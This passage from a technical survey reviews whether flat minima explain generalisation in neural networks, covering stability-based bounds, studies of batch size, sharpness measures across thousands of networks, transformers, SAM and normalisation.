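| 5 | 8 times | 4,096 times |
| 9 | 32 times | about 1 million times |
| 19 | 1,024 times | about 1 trillion times |

Weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, avoids this problem. Earlier work showed that the gap for the solutions it favours has a bound that shrinks as n^(−1/4) for any number of input dimensions, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. With more than seven input dimensions, this is provably faster than the worst case for flat solutions.

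Liang and colleagues also proved that no estimation method can guarantee a mean squared error below order n^(−2/(d+1)) for every function with limited weighted bending. The limit on bending is therefore too loose to make this class of functions easy to learn.

The trouble comes from the edge of the data, where g is small. Even with one input, the corresponding lower bound is n^(−1/2) if the error includes the edges, compared with a rate of n^(−4/5) in the interior. In high dimensions, most of the data are near the edge. About 86% of the volume of a 19-dimensional ball lies within 0.1 of its surface, compared with 10% in one dimension. If a unit's hyperplane is at a distance t from the centre, g is roughly proportional to (1 − t)^(d+2) near the surface. With d = 19 and t = 0.9, this factor is 10⁻²¹.

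A unit near the surface can therefore have very large weights without adding much sharpness, as long as it is active on only a few examples. This is largely due to the factor p², which is only 1/10,000 for a unit active on 1% of the inputs. A high-dimensional ball also has room for a huge number of such units, each cutting off a different small cap of the surface, and together they can fit the noise in many separate places. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering.

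One simulation trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 examples. The true function was linear in ten inputs, and the label noise had variance 1. With a step size of η = 0.9 and no weight decay, the sharpness oscillated around 2/η, or about 2.2. The hidden units developed large weights, but each was active on at most about 10% of the examples. The error was about 1.105. With η = 0.01 and weight decay, the units stayed active, their weights stayed small, and the error was about 0.055.

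Liang and colleagues label both figures as training error, but the figures make sense only as squared distances from the true function. A network that fits the noise exactly has zero error on its training labels but a squared distance of about 1 from the true function. The two runs show that a network can be stable and still overfit, but they don't isolate the effect of flatness because they differ in both step size and weight decay.

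Another set of runs varied the number of inputs from one to five and the number of examples, n, from 32 to 512. Without weight decay, the benefit of more data shrank quickly as inputs were added, and with five inputs the error fell only as about n^(−0.1). With weight decay and smaller steps, the error fell faster than n^(−0.5).

### Spheres and lines

If the inputs lie exactly on a sphere, a limit on sharpness can't exclude any labels. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) proves this by construction. A hyperplane can separate any one point on a sphere from all the others, so each training example can have its own hidden unit. The construction gives each unit an outgoing weight of 1 or −1 and scales its incoming weights so that its activation on that example equals the size of the label, |y|.

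The gradient of the output on that example then involves only the example's own unit and the output bias. The unit's part has a squared length of y² + 2, which counts only 1/n towards the average over examples. If no label is larger than D, the sharpness is at most

1 + (D² + 2)/n

With 300 examples and labels of 1 or −1, this is 1.01, so the solution is stable at any step size up to about 1.98. The labels can be completely random. Some incoming weights may have to be very large, because a point may lie only just beyond its hyperplane, but the sharpness doesn't depend on them.

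This construction needs hidden units with biases. Without them, every unit's hyperplane passes through the centre of the sphere, and a unit can't be active on one small cap alone. For bias-free networks on evenly spread inputs, Liang and colleagues obtain a rate of about n^(−1/4), which doesn't depend on the dimension.

Real data usually fill only a small part of the input space. Most settings of an image's pixels, for example, don't look like an image of anything. Liang and colleagues model this with inputs that lie in a few m-dimensional balls inside a d-dimensional space. The generalisation gap for networks with sharpness up to 2/η then shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)) plus a smaller term, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent depends on m instead of d, though the constants may still depend on d. For data on a set of lines, m is 1, and halving the main term takes 64 times as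 much data whether the lines are in ten dimensions or a thousand.

This is because only the part of a unit's weight vector that lies along the data affects its output. A hyperplane meets a line at a single point, so it can cut off small groups of examples in far fewer ways than it can on a sphere.

In a simulation in 50 dimensions with a noise variance of 1, a network trained on data from a sphere fitted the noisy labels and had a final mean squared distance of 1.02 from the true function. A network trained in the same way on data from 20 lines had a final distance of 0.07. Most hidden units were active on less than 10% of the data in the sphere case, while many were active on 10% to 40% in the lines case.

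Liang and colleagues also compared 30,000 MNIST images with random Gaussian inputs, using the same true function to generate the labels. Gradient descent soon interpolated the labels on the Gaussian inputs, but on the images it resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps. Its errors on the images were larger near the edge of the data, as the theory predicts. The theorem doesn't cover the images, because they don't lie exactly on lines or planes, but the result suggests that approximate structure also helps.

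### Logistic loss

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, whose curvature approaches zero as the network gets more confident. In its two-class version, logistic loss, the labels y are 1 or −1 and the loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−yf(x))). The curvature with respect to the output f is q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of label 1. With squared error, this curvature is constant.

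The exclusion of noisy interpolating solutions therefore fails, even with one input. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, took n evenly spaced inputs and any set of labels. They constructed a network that gives every training example the right label with an output of size γ. Its sharpness is at most a constant times

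(n²γ + 1)exp(−γ)

With 100 examples, this expression is about 4.5 for γ = 10 and 0.0004 for γ = 20. Making the outputs larger therefore makes the solution arbitrarily flat, even though it has memorised every label. If the labels are noisy, the solution makes wrong predictions with high confidence on many new examples.

Flatness does limit bending where the network is uncertain. Qiao and Wang count the training inputs at which |f(x)| is at most a threshold γ, and prove a bound similar to the one for squared error. It applies between the leftmost and rightmost of these inputs and is strongest in the middle. The bound is looser if the network is uncertain at few inputs or if γ is large. If half the training inputs have |f(x)| of at most 1 (predicted probabilities between 27% and 73%), the bound allows about ten times as much total bending as it would if every example's loss had a curvature of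 1.

To turn this into a guarantee for new labels, Qiao and Wang assume that the network already generalises weakly, meaning that its expected loss approaches that of the true function as the data grow, however slowly. They also assume that the outputs are bounded, that the true function has limited bending, and that the network's training loss in the relevant interval is no higher than the true function's. The excess loss in that interval then falls as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible rate. Flatness does not guarantee weak generalisation, so that assumption needs a separate justification. It holds, for example, if the length of the weight vector grows more slowly than n by a clear margin and the network fits the training labels at least as well as the true function does.

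In the paper's simulations with 80, 160 and 400 examples, gradient descent at a constant step size did not converge to the memorising solutions, especially with more data, even though these solutions exist and are stable. The theorems don't explain why, because they don't account for where training starts or the path it takes.

### The flattest solutions of all

The results so far apply to every solution with a sharpness of at most 2/η. Stronger guarantees exist for the solutions with the lowest Hessian trace. The clearest examples come from matrix recovery, where the task is to reconstruct a matrix M from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of M's entries. The estimate is a product UVᵀ, and training adjusts the entries of U and V. Reconstruction is possible if M has low rank, because its rows are then all combinations of a few patterns.

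A 2 × 2 matrix with one missing entry shows how flatness helps. Suppose the three known entries are all 1, and the loss is the sum of squared errors on them. A model with 2 × 2 factors U and V can fit the known entries exactly, whatever value it gives the missing one. The table shows the lowest Hessian trace for several values of the missing entry.

| Value of the missing entry | Lowest Hessian trace |
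|---|---|
| −1 | 16.5 |
| 0 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 |

The flattest solution fills in a 1, which gives a matrix of rank one. At an exact fit, the trace is a weighted sum of the squared entries of U and V. For a given product UVᵀ, the smallest possible value of this sum is proportional to the sum of the singular values of a rescaled version of the matrix, and minimising the sum of singular values tends to produce low rank. If the true missing entry were 0, the flattest solution would be wrong.

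Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* that, for a large d × d matrix M of rank r, on the order of rd random Gaussian measurements are enough for every flattest solution to recover M exactly, with high probability. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5 has a million entries, but a constant times 5,000 measurements are enough. The result holds for any number of columns above r in U and V, so the model can be far more flexible than the task requires.

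Ding and colleagues also proved exact recovery for several related problems, including matrices with a few corrupted entries and two-layer networks whose units square their inputs. When each measurement reveals a single entry, as in the example above, they proved only approximate recovery, although their simulations suggest that recovery is exact.

*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) extends this approach to a wider class of two-layer networks, including ReLU networks. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels depend on only a few directions in the input space. The first theorem concerns interpolating solutions that do badly on new data because their incoming weights are poorly aligned with those directions. For ReLU units, the trace of such a solution is at least of order √n times a lower bound that applies to all interpolating solutions. Rescaling these bad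 solutions can't make them as flat as the flattest good ones.

Under their second theorem, every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of this lower bound generalises if the labels contain very little noise and a network of the same type can represent the true function almost exactly. The theorem requires at least 2n hidden units, which means the standard deviation of the noise must shrink faster than 1/n as the dataset grows. In simulations where the labels depended on one direction in the input space, the flattest solution generalised with leaky ReLU and quadratic units but not with ordinary ReLU units.

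These theorems don't say that gradient descent finds the flattest solutions, and full-batch training usually stops well short of them.

### Deeper networks

Whether a sharpness limit excludes a function can depend on the network's architecture. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units, but some approximations are too sharp to be stable. Nacson and colleagues found a function that stable networks with one hidden layer can't approximate closely at any fixed step size, although a network with two hidden layers can compute it exactly at a stable minimum. They also proved that networks with one hidden layer can approximate sufficiently smooth functions at stable minima.

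No comparable formula exists for how much a deep network's function can bend. Liang and colleagues expect it will be hard to trace the effect of the sharpness limit through many layers without the bounds becoming vacuous.

*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach that doesn't depend on the number of layers. Training with large steps may never settle at a single point, so the paper bounds the largest generalisation gap in the set of weights that training keeps visiting. The bound depends on the dimension of this set, which can be much smaller than the number of parameters.

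The dimension estimate compares the directions in which a step pushes nearby weights apart with those in which it pulls them together. For example, if a step stretches one direction by 10% and shrinks ten others by 1% each, a small volume shrinks slightly, to 1.1 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.995 of its original size. The sharpness alone reflects only the stretching, so the calculation uses the whole spectrum of the Hessian.

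Tuci and colleagues applied their measure to fully connected networks and to GPT-2, a language model. But the measure depends on the expansion rates throughout the set that training visits, so one can't calculate it from the step size alone. Mulayoff and colleagues' formula gives a limit before training starts.

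## Does measured flatness predict test performance?

Measured flatness often predicts which of two similar networks does better on new data if they differ in step size, batch size or weight decay. It is a much worse predictor if they differ in dropout or data augmentation, or if they started from a pre-trained model, and sometimes the flatter network does worse. The theorems for shallow networks don't establish whether flatness predicts test performance in deep ones, so the evidence comes from training many networks and comparing their flatness with their test results.

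### Small and large batches

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, ran the experiment that did most to revive interest in flat minima. They trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set. They ran each combination from five random starting points until the loss stopped improving. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case.

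One way to measure sharpness is to let each weight wᵢ move by up to 0.001 × (|wᵢ| + 1) and search for the combination of moves that raises the training loss the most. The score is that rise divided by 1 + L, times 100, where L is the training loss before the weights move.

| Network and data | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches | Test accuracy lost with large batches (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
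| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.2 | 205 | 0.2 |
| Fully connected, speech | 1.4 | 311 | 4.6 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 28.6 | 707 | 2.8 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 8.7 | 925 | 2.0 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 29.9 | 259 | 3.1 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 12.8 | 422 | 5.3 |

Large batches gave a sharper minimum and a lower test accuracy in all six comparisons. But a larger increase in sharpness didn't reliably mean a larger drop in accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose 167-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while for the shallow CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rose less than ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Sharpness doesn't reliably rank different architectures by test accuracy either. The deep CIFAR-10 network trained with large batches had the highest sharpness in the table, yet its test accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 80.0% for the much flatter shallow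 network.

Keskar and colleagues also switched from small to large batches partway through training. When they switched early, training still ended at a sharp minimum with poor test accuracy. Switching after enough small-batch epochs led to a flatter minimum and better test accuracy. This fits their view that gradient noise drives the weights out of sharp regions early in training.

Changing the batch size also changed other aspects of training. With 50,000 images, an epoch has about 195 updates for batches of 256 and 10 for batches of 5,000. Small-batch runs ended 3 to 10 times further from their starting weights than large-batch runs. The networks also used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity using its average and spread over the current batch, so the batch size affected what the network computed during training.

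Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, adjusted these factors one by one. The variance of an SGD step is proportional to η²/B, where η is the step size and B is the batch size, so they raised the step size in proportion to the square root of the batch size. They also calculated the normalisation statistics over small groups within each large batch. In one example, these two changes reduced the drop in test accuracy from 5 points to 1 or 2. When they also trained for as many updates as the small-batch run, the drop disappeared.

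For some tasks, other groups found a remedy that needs less computation. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy. The method was to raise the step size in proportion to the batch size, after a warm-up with smaller steps.

So large batches don't inherently generalise worse. Flatness could still explain why the adjustments work, as Hoffer and colleagues suggest. They found that the distance from the starting weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates, so a wide minimum could take a long time to reach. But they assume in this argument that wide minima generalise better.

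An experiment in the appendix of Keskar and colleagues' paper counts against that assumption. They trained the four convolutional networks on randomly shifted, rotated and flipped images. Large-batch training then came within about 1.5 percentage points of small-batch test accuracy on two networks and slightly exceeded it on the other two. The large-batch minima were still sharp, with sharpness scores from 103 to 469, far above any small-batch score in the table.

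### Thousands of networks, forty measures

If a study compares only two batch sizes, anything that differs between the two groups of networks will seem to predict test accuracy. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) therefore varied seven settings at once: step size, batch size, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), depth, width and optimiser. Three values of each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. With repeats and a second dataset, of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks and tested over 40 measures as predictors of generalisation.

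They stopped each run when its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01. Otherwise, differences in training loss could have predicted the generalisation gap by themselves.

They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. For every pair of networks, they checked whether the network with the higher value of the measure also had the larger generalisation gap. τ is the share of pairs where it did minus the share where it did not. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.5 means the measure orders 75% of pairs correctly.

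A measure can score well on τ by tracking a single influential setting. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure based only on a network's depth, and otherwise random, would score 0.362. They therefore also calculated τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, averaged it over the groups for each setting, and then averaged over the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this controlled version.

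The best sharpness measure scored 0.516. It is the inverse of the largest worst-case perturbation, scaled to the size of each weight, that keeps the training error at or below 10%. A similar measure without the scaling scored 0.398, and two measures based on random noise scored 0.360 and 0.315. Among the alternatives to sharpness, the number of parameters scored −0.154, and a well-known bound based on the layers' largest singular values scored −0.434. The noise-based measures follow the PAC-Bayes bound more closely, so the theory does not easily explain why a worst-case measure did best.

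The next table splits the winning score by setting. The last column gives the score for ranking networks by the setting itself, with the values that practitioners expect to help (larger steps, for example) ranked first.

| Setting that differs | Best sharpness measure | The setting itself |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| Step size | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.652 |
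| Optimiser | 0.297 | −0.055 |
| Width | 0.269 | 0.171 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | 0.969 |

Sharpness predicted the generalisation gap hardly any better than the step size or weight decay setting itself did. For dropout, sharpness was a far worse predictor than the setting, because dropout reliably reduced the gap but had almost no consistent effect on sharpness.

A high score in this table could mean that larger steps cause flatness, which causes good generalisation, or that larger steps cause both separately. Jiang and colleagues tried to tell these apart by calculating how much information a measure gives about the generalisation gap when any two of the settings are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best sharpness measure scored 0.054, while the true gap with random noise of 5 percentage points added scored 0.050. Sharpness therefore carried some information beyond any two settings,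 though the test can't control for all seven at once.

Averaging also hides the conditions in which a measure fails. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 measures from this line of work by their worst case instead of their average. Every measure had at least one set of experimental conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Some measures were fairly reliable on the house-number dataset alone, but none was reliable across both datasets.

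### Transformers and fine-tuning

Both of these studies used small images and mostly convolutional networks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) studied larger models, mainly transformers, in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They measured adaptive sharpness, which doesn't change when the layers are rescaled. They also used a version that standardises the network's outputs so that confidence alone can't lower it. Each comparison used networks with the same architecture and measured their sharpness on the same training examples.

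The first group was 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. Low sharpness didn't predict low test error with either version of the measure. With standardised outputs, sharpness separated networks trained with dropout or a similar technique from the rest, but that division didn't match differences in test error. Without standardisation, the flattest networks tended to have the highest test error.

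The second group consisted of 71 versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images with captions. Other researchers had fine-tuned these versions on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness didn't predict which versions did best on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On altered test sets, such as sketches of the same kinds of object, flatter versions consistently did worse. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the step size. Large steps in fine-tuning lead to flatter solutions but also overwrite features that CLIP learnt from a much larger dataset, and those features help with unusual images.

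The third group, 50 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, is the cleanest test. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the data, so no setting could affect both sharpness and test error. The rank correlation between sharpness and test error never exceeded 0.04. All the copies did about equally well on the ordinary test set, so there was little to predict. But on one harder set of sentences their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, and sharpness didn't predict those either.

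Many of the ImageNet networks had not reached a low training loss, so their sharpness may partly have reflected slope instead of curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. They tried 12 definitions of sharpness. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks had clearly lower test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they standardised the outputs. For the transformers it was as low as −0.68, and networks whose sharpness differed tenfold could have the same test error.

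Throughout these CIFAR-10 runs, networks trained with larger steps had lower adaptive sharpness, especially within a group with the same augmentation. This plausibly explains the earlier successes. Sharpness appears to predict generalisation when larger steps improve a network, but the prediction reverses when they harm it, as in fine-tuning CLIP. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that batch size, momentum and weight decay affect the noise in training in much the same way as step size. Studies that vary all of them may therefore count the same trend several times.

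They also doubt that any one definition of sharpness could work for all data. Their example is a network that gives each input its own pair of weights, so that it computes β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each β is the product of a pair. With a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute values of the βs, and worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. Compare two solutions with four inputs:

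| Solution (β₁, β₂, β₃, β₄) | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 1 |

The first solution is flatter on average and the second is flatter in the worst case. The average-case measure is the better guide if the true answer depends on only a few inputs, and the worst-case measure is better if it depends on many inputs about equally. Even across 200 such networks trained on data where only a few inputs matter, the correlation using the average-case measure was only about 0.8.

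### Sharper networks that generalise better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, argue that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learnt, and that this complexity may help or hurt performance on new data. They trained image networks with and without common methods for reducing overfitting. For each of ten seeds, every version started from the same weights and was trained on the data in the same order.

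The table gives their averages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Relative flatness here is that of the final layer, and despite the name, a higher value means a sharper minimum. Each training accuracy is the sum of the test accuracy and the generalisation gap.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 |
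| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Augmentation | 99% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 98% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

Ranking the methods by test accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by sharpness. The same broad pattern appeared with other architectures and on CIFAR-100, though not for every method.

Differences in confidence probably exaggerate the effect of augmentation. The plain network's training loss was about 0.0001. A network that misclassifies 1% of its training images has a loss of at least 0.007, because it assigns the right class a probability of at most one half on each of those images. The plain network was therefore far more confident about its training data, and confidence alone flattens cross-entropy. But confidence can't easily explain the whole table, because SAM doubled the relative flatness value and raised test accuracy by 7 points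 while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate points on two concentric circles, to show that sharpness doesn't have to mean memorisation. As they moved the circles closer together, relative flatness and a second measure, the Fisher–Rao norm, both rose, although every network classified all the test points correctly. A boundary between two close classes has to be more precise, whether or not the network has memorised anything.

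Replacing true labels with random ones also increased both measures. On CIFAR-10, the Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.03 to 283. Much of that rise may have nothing to do with curvature, because the norm depends on how the loss responds when all the weights grow together, and Mason-Williams and colleagues calculated it on the original labels, which the memorising network gets mostly wrong. Relative flatness is a fairer comparison because the curvature of the final layer doesn't depend on the labels. Relative flatness rose only from 34 to 47, so by this measure memorising random labels sharpened the network by about 40%. Augmentation, which greatly improved the network, sharpened it more than 80-fold.

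Among the networks trained without regularisation, however, flatter ones had smaller generalisation gaps. The trend vanished among those trained with both augmentation and SAM. A trend that holds within one group but reverses when the groups are pooled is an example of Simpson's paradox. Andriushchenko and colleagues' ResNets show a similar pattern.

### Relative flatness and delayed generalisation

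Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about flatness in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* by following networks over time. They used grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later begins to do well on new data. This long delay makes it possible to see which other changes coincide with generalisation.

In one experiment, a two-layer transformer trained for a million steps on half of the examples in a modular arithmetic task (addition that wraps around like hours on a clock). Its relative flatness value, which is lower for flatter minima, stayed high while the network memorised and fell sharply at about the time it began to generalise. By contrast, neural collapse, in which the network's internal representations of each class shrink towards a single point, had already begun during memorisation. Training an image network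 to avoid collapse didn't reduce its test accuracy.

Timing alone can't show that flatness matters, so they also rewarded sharpness during training. With this reward, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 reached a validation accuracy of about 60%, compared with 78% at best. A vision transformer on 100 classes of ImageNet reached about 38%, compared with 43% at best. After they removed the reward, accuracy recovered and the relative flatness values fell, from 2,210 to 1.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 22,213 to 313 on ImageNet. They conclude that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation, provided the features represent the data well and similar features usually have the same label.

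Han and colleagues acknowledge that, besides changing flatness, the reward opposed the ordinary loss, because it used a proxy for relative flatness that rises when predictions become less certain. When they removed the reward, they also added standard regularisation, which helped the recovery.

Opazo repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment five times. The reward lowered test accuracy by 10.6 points on average, and accuracy recovered when the reward was removed. But none of the five runs showed the pattern of delayed generalisation, in which a network memorises the training data but stays at least ten points behind. One of three runs with Han and colleagues' original code did. In another test on modular addition, Opazo kept the shortcut at about 100 times its normal value by altering a part of the weights that doesn't affect predictions. The networks began to generalise at exactly the same step as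 before. The experiments show that this reward can suppress generalisation, but not that good generalisation requires exact relative flatness.

### How both findings can be right

If flatness is necessary for good test performance but not sufficient, some flat networks will still do badly, so the flat but inaccurate plain ResNet is no counterexample. The sharp and accurate ResNets trained with augmentation count against this claim only if every good network must reach the same level of flatness. Han and colleagues' results make such a level unlikely, since their recovered networks had values of 1.9 on one task and 313 on another.

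The two studies also make different comparisons. Han and colleagues compare a network with itself at another time, or with and without a reward for sharpness, while Mason-Williams and colleagues compare finished networks that learnt from differently prepared data. Relative flatness depends on how uncertain a network is about its training examples. A reward for sharpness creates uncertainty by interfering with learning, which lowers test accuracy, whereas augmentation creates it by making the training task harder, which forces the network to learn features that also work on new images. The measure can therefore rise in both cases, while test accuracy falls in the first and rises in the second.

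### Which comparisons flatness ranks well

Flatness predicts test performance most reliably when the networks share the same architecture, data and augmentation, and are trained from scratch to the same low loss with different step sizes, batch sizes or weight decay. Most of the good results come from convolutional networks. Taleghani and colleagues recently found a strong positive correlation between generalisation and their version of relative flatness for convolutional layers. In such comparisons, though, the training settings often predict test performance about as well as flatness does.

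Measured flatness poorly predicts which networks will perform better on test data when they differ in augmentation or dropout settings, architecture or task, or when they are fine-tuned transformers. On images or sentences unlike the training data, flatter networks can perform worse than sharper ones.

The result also depends on whether flatness is meant to predict the generalisation gap or test accuracy. When Mason-Williams and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, a smaller set of photographs, augmentation reduced the generalisation gap from 49.6 points to 20.0 but raised test accuracy only from 50.3% to 50.8%. The gap shrank almost entirely because accuracy on the training images fell, so even a measure that predicted the gap perfectly would have been little help in choosing which network to use.

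## Does reducing sharpness improve test performance?

Reducing sharpness often goes with better test performance in small-batch training. With large batches, it can make no difference to test performance or slightly worsen it. Larger steps and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) both lower sharpness, but they change other things too, and sharpness alone doesn't account for their benefits. In some constructed problems, a perfectly flat solution does badly on new data while a sharper one does well.

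### Larger steps, larger weights

Matveev and colleagues varied the step size and kept almost everything else fixed. Their basic network had two layers of 200 hidden units and trained on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. Every run began at the same weights and stopped at the same training loss.

The results changed abruptly at a critical step size of about

η_c = 2 / (the greatest sharpness on the gradient-flow path)

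For example, if the sharpness on that path never exceeds 50, the critical step size η_c is 0.04. With smaller steps, gradient descent never reaches its stability limit and ends with nearly the same sharpness and weight norm (the overall size of the weights) as gradient flow, even if it takes a somewhat different path. Halving a step size below η_c therefore changes very little. Above η_c, training reaches the edge of stability, the final sharpness follows 2/η, and the weights generally get larger.

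The critical value η_c depends on when training stops. Training to a lower loss lengthens the gradient-flow path, so the maximum sharpness along it cannot decrease and η_c cannot increase. The same transition appeared in convolutional networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer. It also appeared with other measures of norm and sharpness, including some that are unaffected by rescaling.

The effect on test loss was less consistent. The test loss curve had a clear U-shape on MNIST with squared error, a weaker one on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, and none on CIFAR-10 with squared error. Steps below η_c never gave the best result. The norm changed along with the sharpness, so we can't tell from these runs which of the two caused the differences in test loss.

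### Between the smallest norm and the flattest minimum

A very small network shows how the best solution can lie between the two extremes. It uses the square of each weight as the slope for one input:

f(x) = w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ + …

Matveev and colleagues trained it on a single example with noise added to the label. Suppose there are two inputs, the true function is x₁ + x₂, and the example is x = (2, 1) with label 3. If the two slopes are β₁ and β₂, every exact fit satisfies 2β₁ + β₂ = 3, which leaves a line of solutions. The squared weight norm is β₁ + β₂, and the sharpness is 4(4β₁ + β₂).

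| Slopes (β₁, β₂) | Squared norm | Sharpness | Mean squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0), smallest norm | 1.5 | 24 | 1.25 |
| (1, 1), true function | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| (0.5, 2) | 2.5 | 16 | 1.25 |
| (0, 3), flattest | 3 | 12 | 5 |

The errors are calculated for new inputs that are independent and have mean zero and variance 1. The smallest-norm solution uses only the larger input, because a given slope contributes more to the output there. The flattest solution uses only the smaller input, because curvature depends on the square of the input.

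Gradient flow from small, equal weights ends close to the solution in the first row. A step size of 0.1 limits the sharpness to 20, which excludes that solution and only just allows the true function. A step size of 0.125 limits the sharpness to 16, which also excludes the true function. If gradient descent settles near the sharpness limit, the error falls and then rises as the step size increases.

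In the simulations, gradient descent settled near its limit at moderate step sizes. At many larger step sizes it diverged, even though some solutions were still stable, so it never reached the flattest solution. Matveev and colleagues suggest this could be why real networks don't always show the rising half of the U. They also analysed a similar classification model in which the flattest solution does better than the one with the smallest norm, so neither flatness nor a small norm is the better guide in general.

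### Lower sharpness without better accuracy

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, looked for changes to training that lower sharpness without improving accuracy. They mostly trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 until it classified 99% of the training images correctly. For their dropout experiments, they used a smaller network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

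| Change to training | Sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger steps, batches of 100 | falls | rises |
| Larger steps, batches of 5,000 | falls | levels off |
| Step size and batch size raised in proportion | falls | stays about the same |
| Stronger SAM, batches of 100 | falls | rises |
| Stronger SAM, batches of 5,000 | falls | falls slightly |
| More dropout | falls | rises slightly, then falls |
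| Batch normalisation added | changes little | falls with small steps, rises with large ones |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile with the idea that large steps help because they lower sharpness. With large batches, large steps still lowered sharpness but no longer helped. Some small-batch and large-batch runs also ended at similar sharpness, yet the small-batch runs were much more accurate, which counts against the idea that sharpness only has to fall below some threshold to matter.

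In the third row, accuracy followed the ratio of step size to batch size, which suggests another explanation. The minibatch penalty on differences between the examples' gradients depends on this ratio. Raising step size and batch size in proportion leaves the penalty about the same, while the larger steps lower the limit on sharpness.

Networks with batch normalisation were an exception, as larger steps and SAM improved their accuracy even with batches of 5,000, though the SAM result came from one run per setting. Kaur and colleagues also warn that their findings concern only the largest Hessian eigenvalue and may not hold for the trace.

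### Normalisation and weight decay

Normalisation also changes what sharpness measures. If a network normalises the output of every layer, multiplying all its weights by a constant leaves its predictions unchanged. But doubling the weights divides the curvature by four, so ordinary sharpness depends on an arbitrary scale. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, avoid this by measuring sharpness after rescaling the weight vector to length 1. They call the result spherical sharpness, and it satisfies

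sharpness = spherical sharpness / ‖w‖²

In these networks weight decay does not directly affect the predictions, but it shrinks the weights, which raises the ordinary sharpness. Suppose η is 0.01, so the stability limit is 200, and the spherical sharpness is 800. When the weights have length 3, the sharpness is about 89 and training is stable, but by the time they have shrunk to length 2, the sharpness has reached the limit of 200.

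Any further shrinking makes the weights oscillate across the valley, and the oscillation pushes them along the floor towards lower spherical sharpness. It also produces larger gradients, which are perpendicular to the weight vector, so they lengthen it and make training stable again. Weight decay then shrinks the weights, and the cycle repeats. Without weight decay, flattening stops once the sharpness is safely below 2/η, but here weight decay keeps bringing training back to that limit.

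Lyu and colleagues proved that, near a smooth valley of minima, gradient descent with weight decay follows a path along which spherical sharpness steadily falls. The proof requires the product of the step size and the weight-decay rate to be small, and the largest eigenvalue to be unique.

In one test of this, a normalised VGG-11 was trained on CIFAR-10 using full batches. The network fitted every training image after about 680 steps, when its test accuracy was 69.1%. As training continued to about 47,000 steps, the spherical sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, and test accuracy rose to 84.3%. The ordinary sharpness stayed near 2/η, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the flattening.

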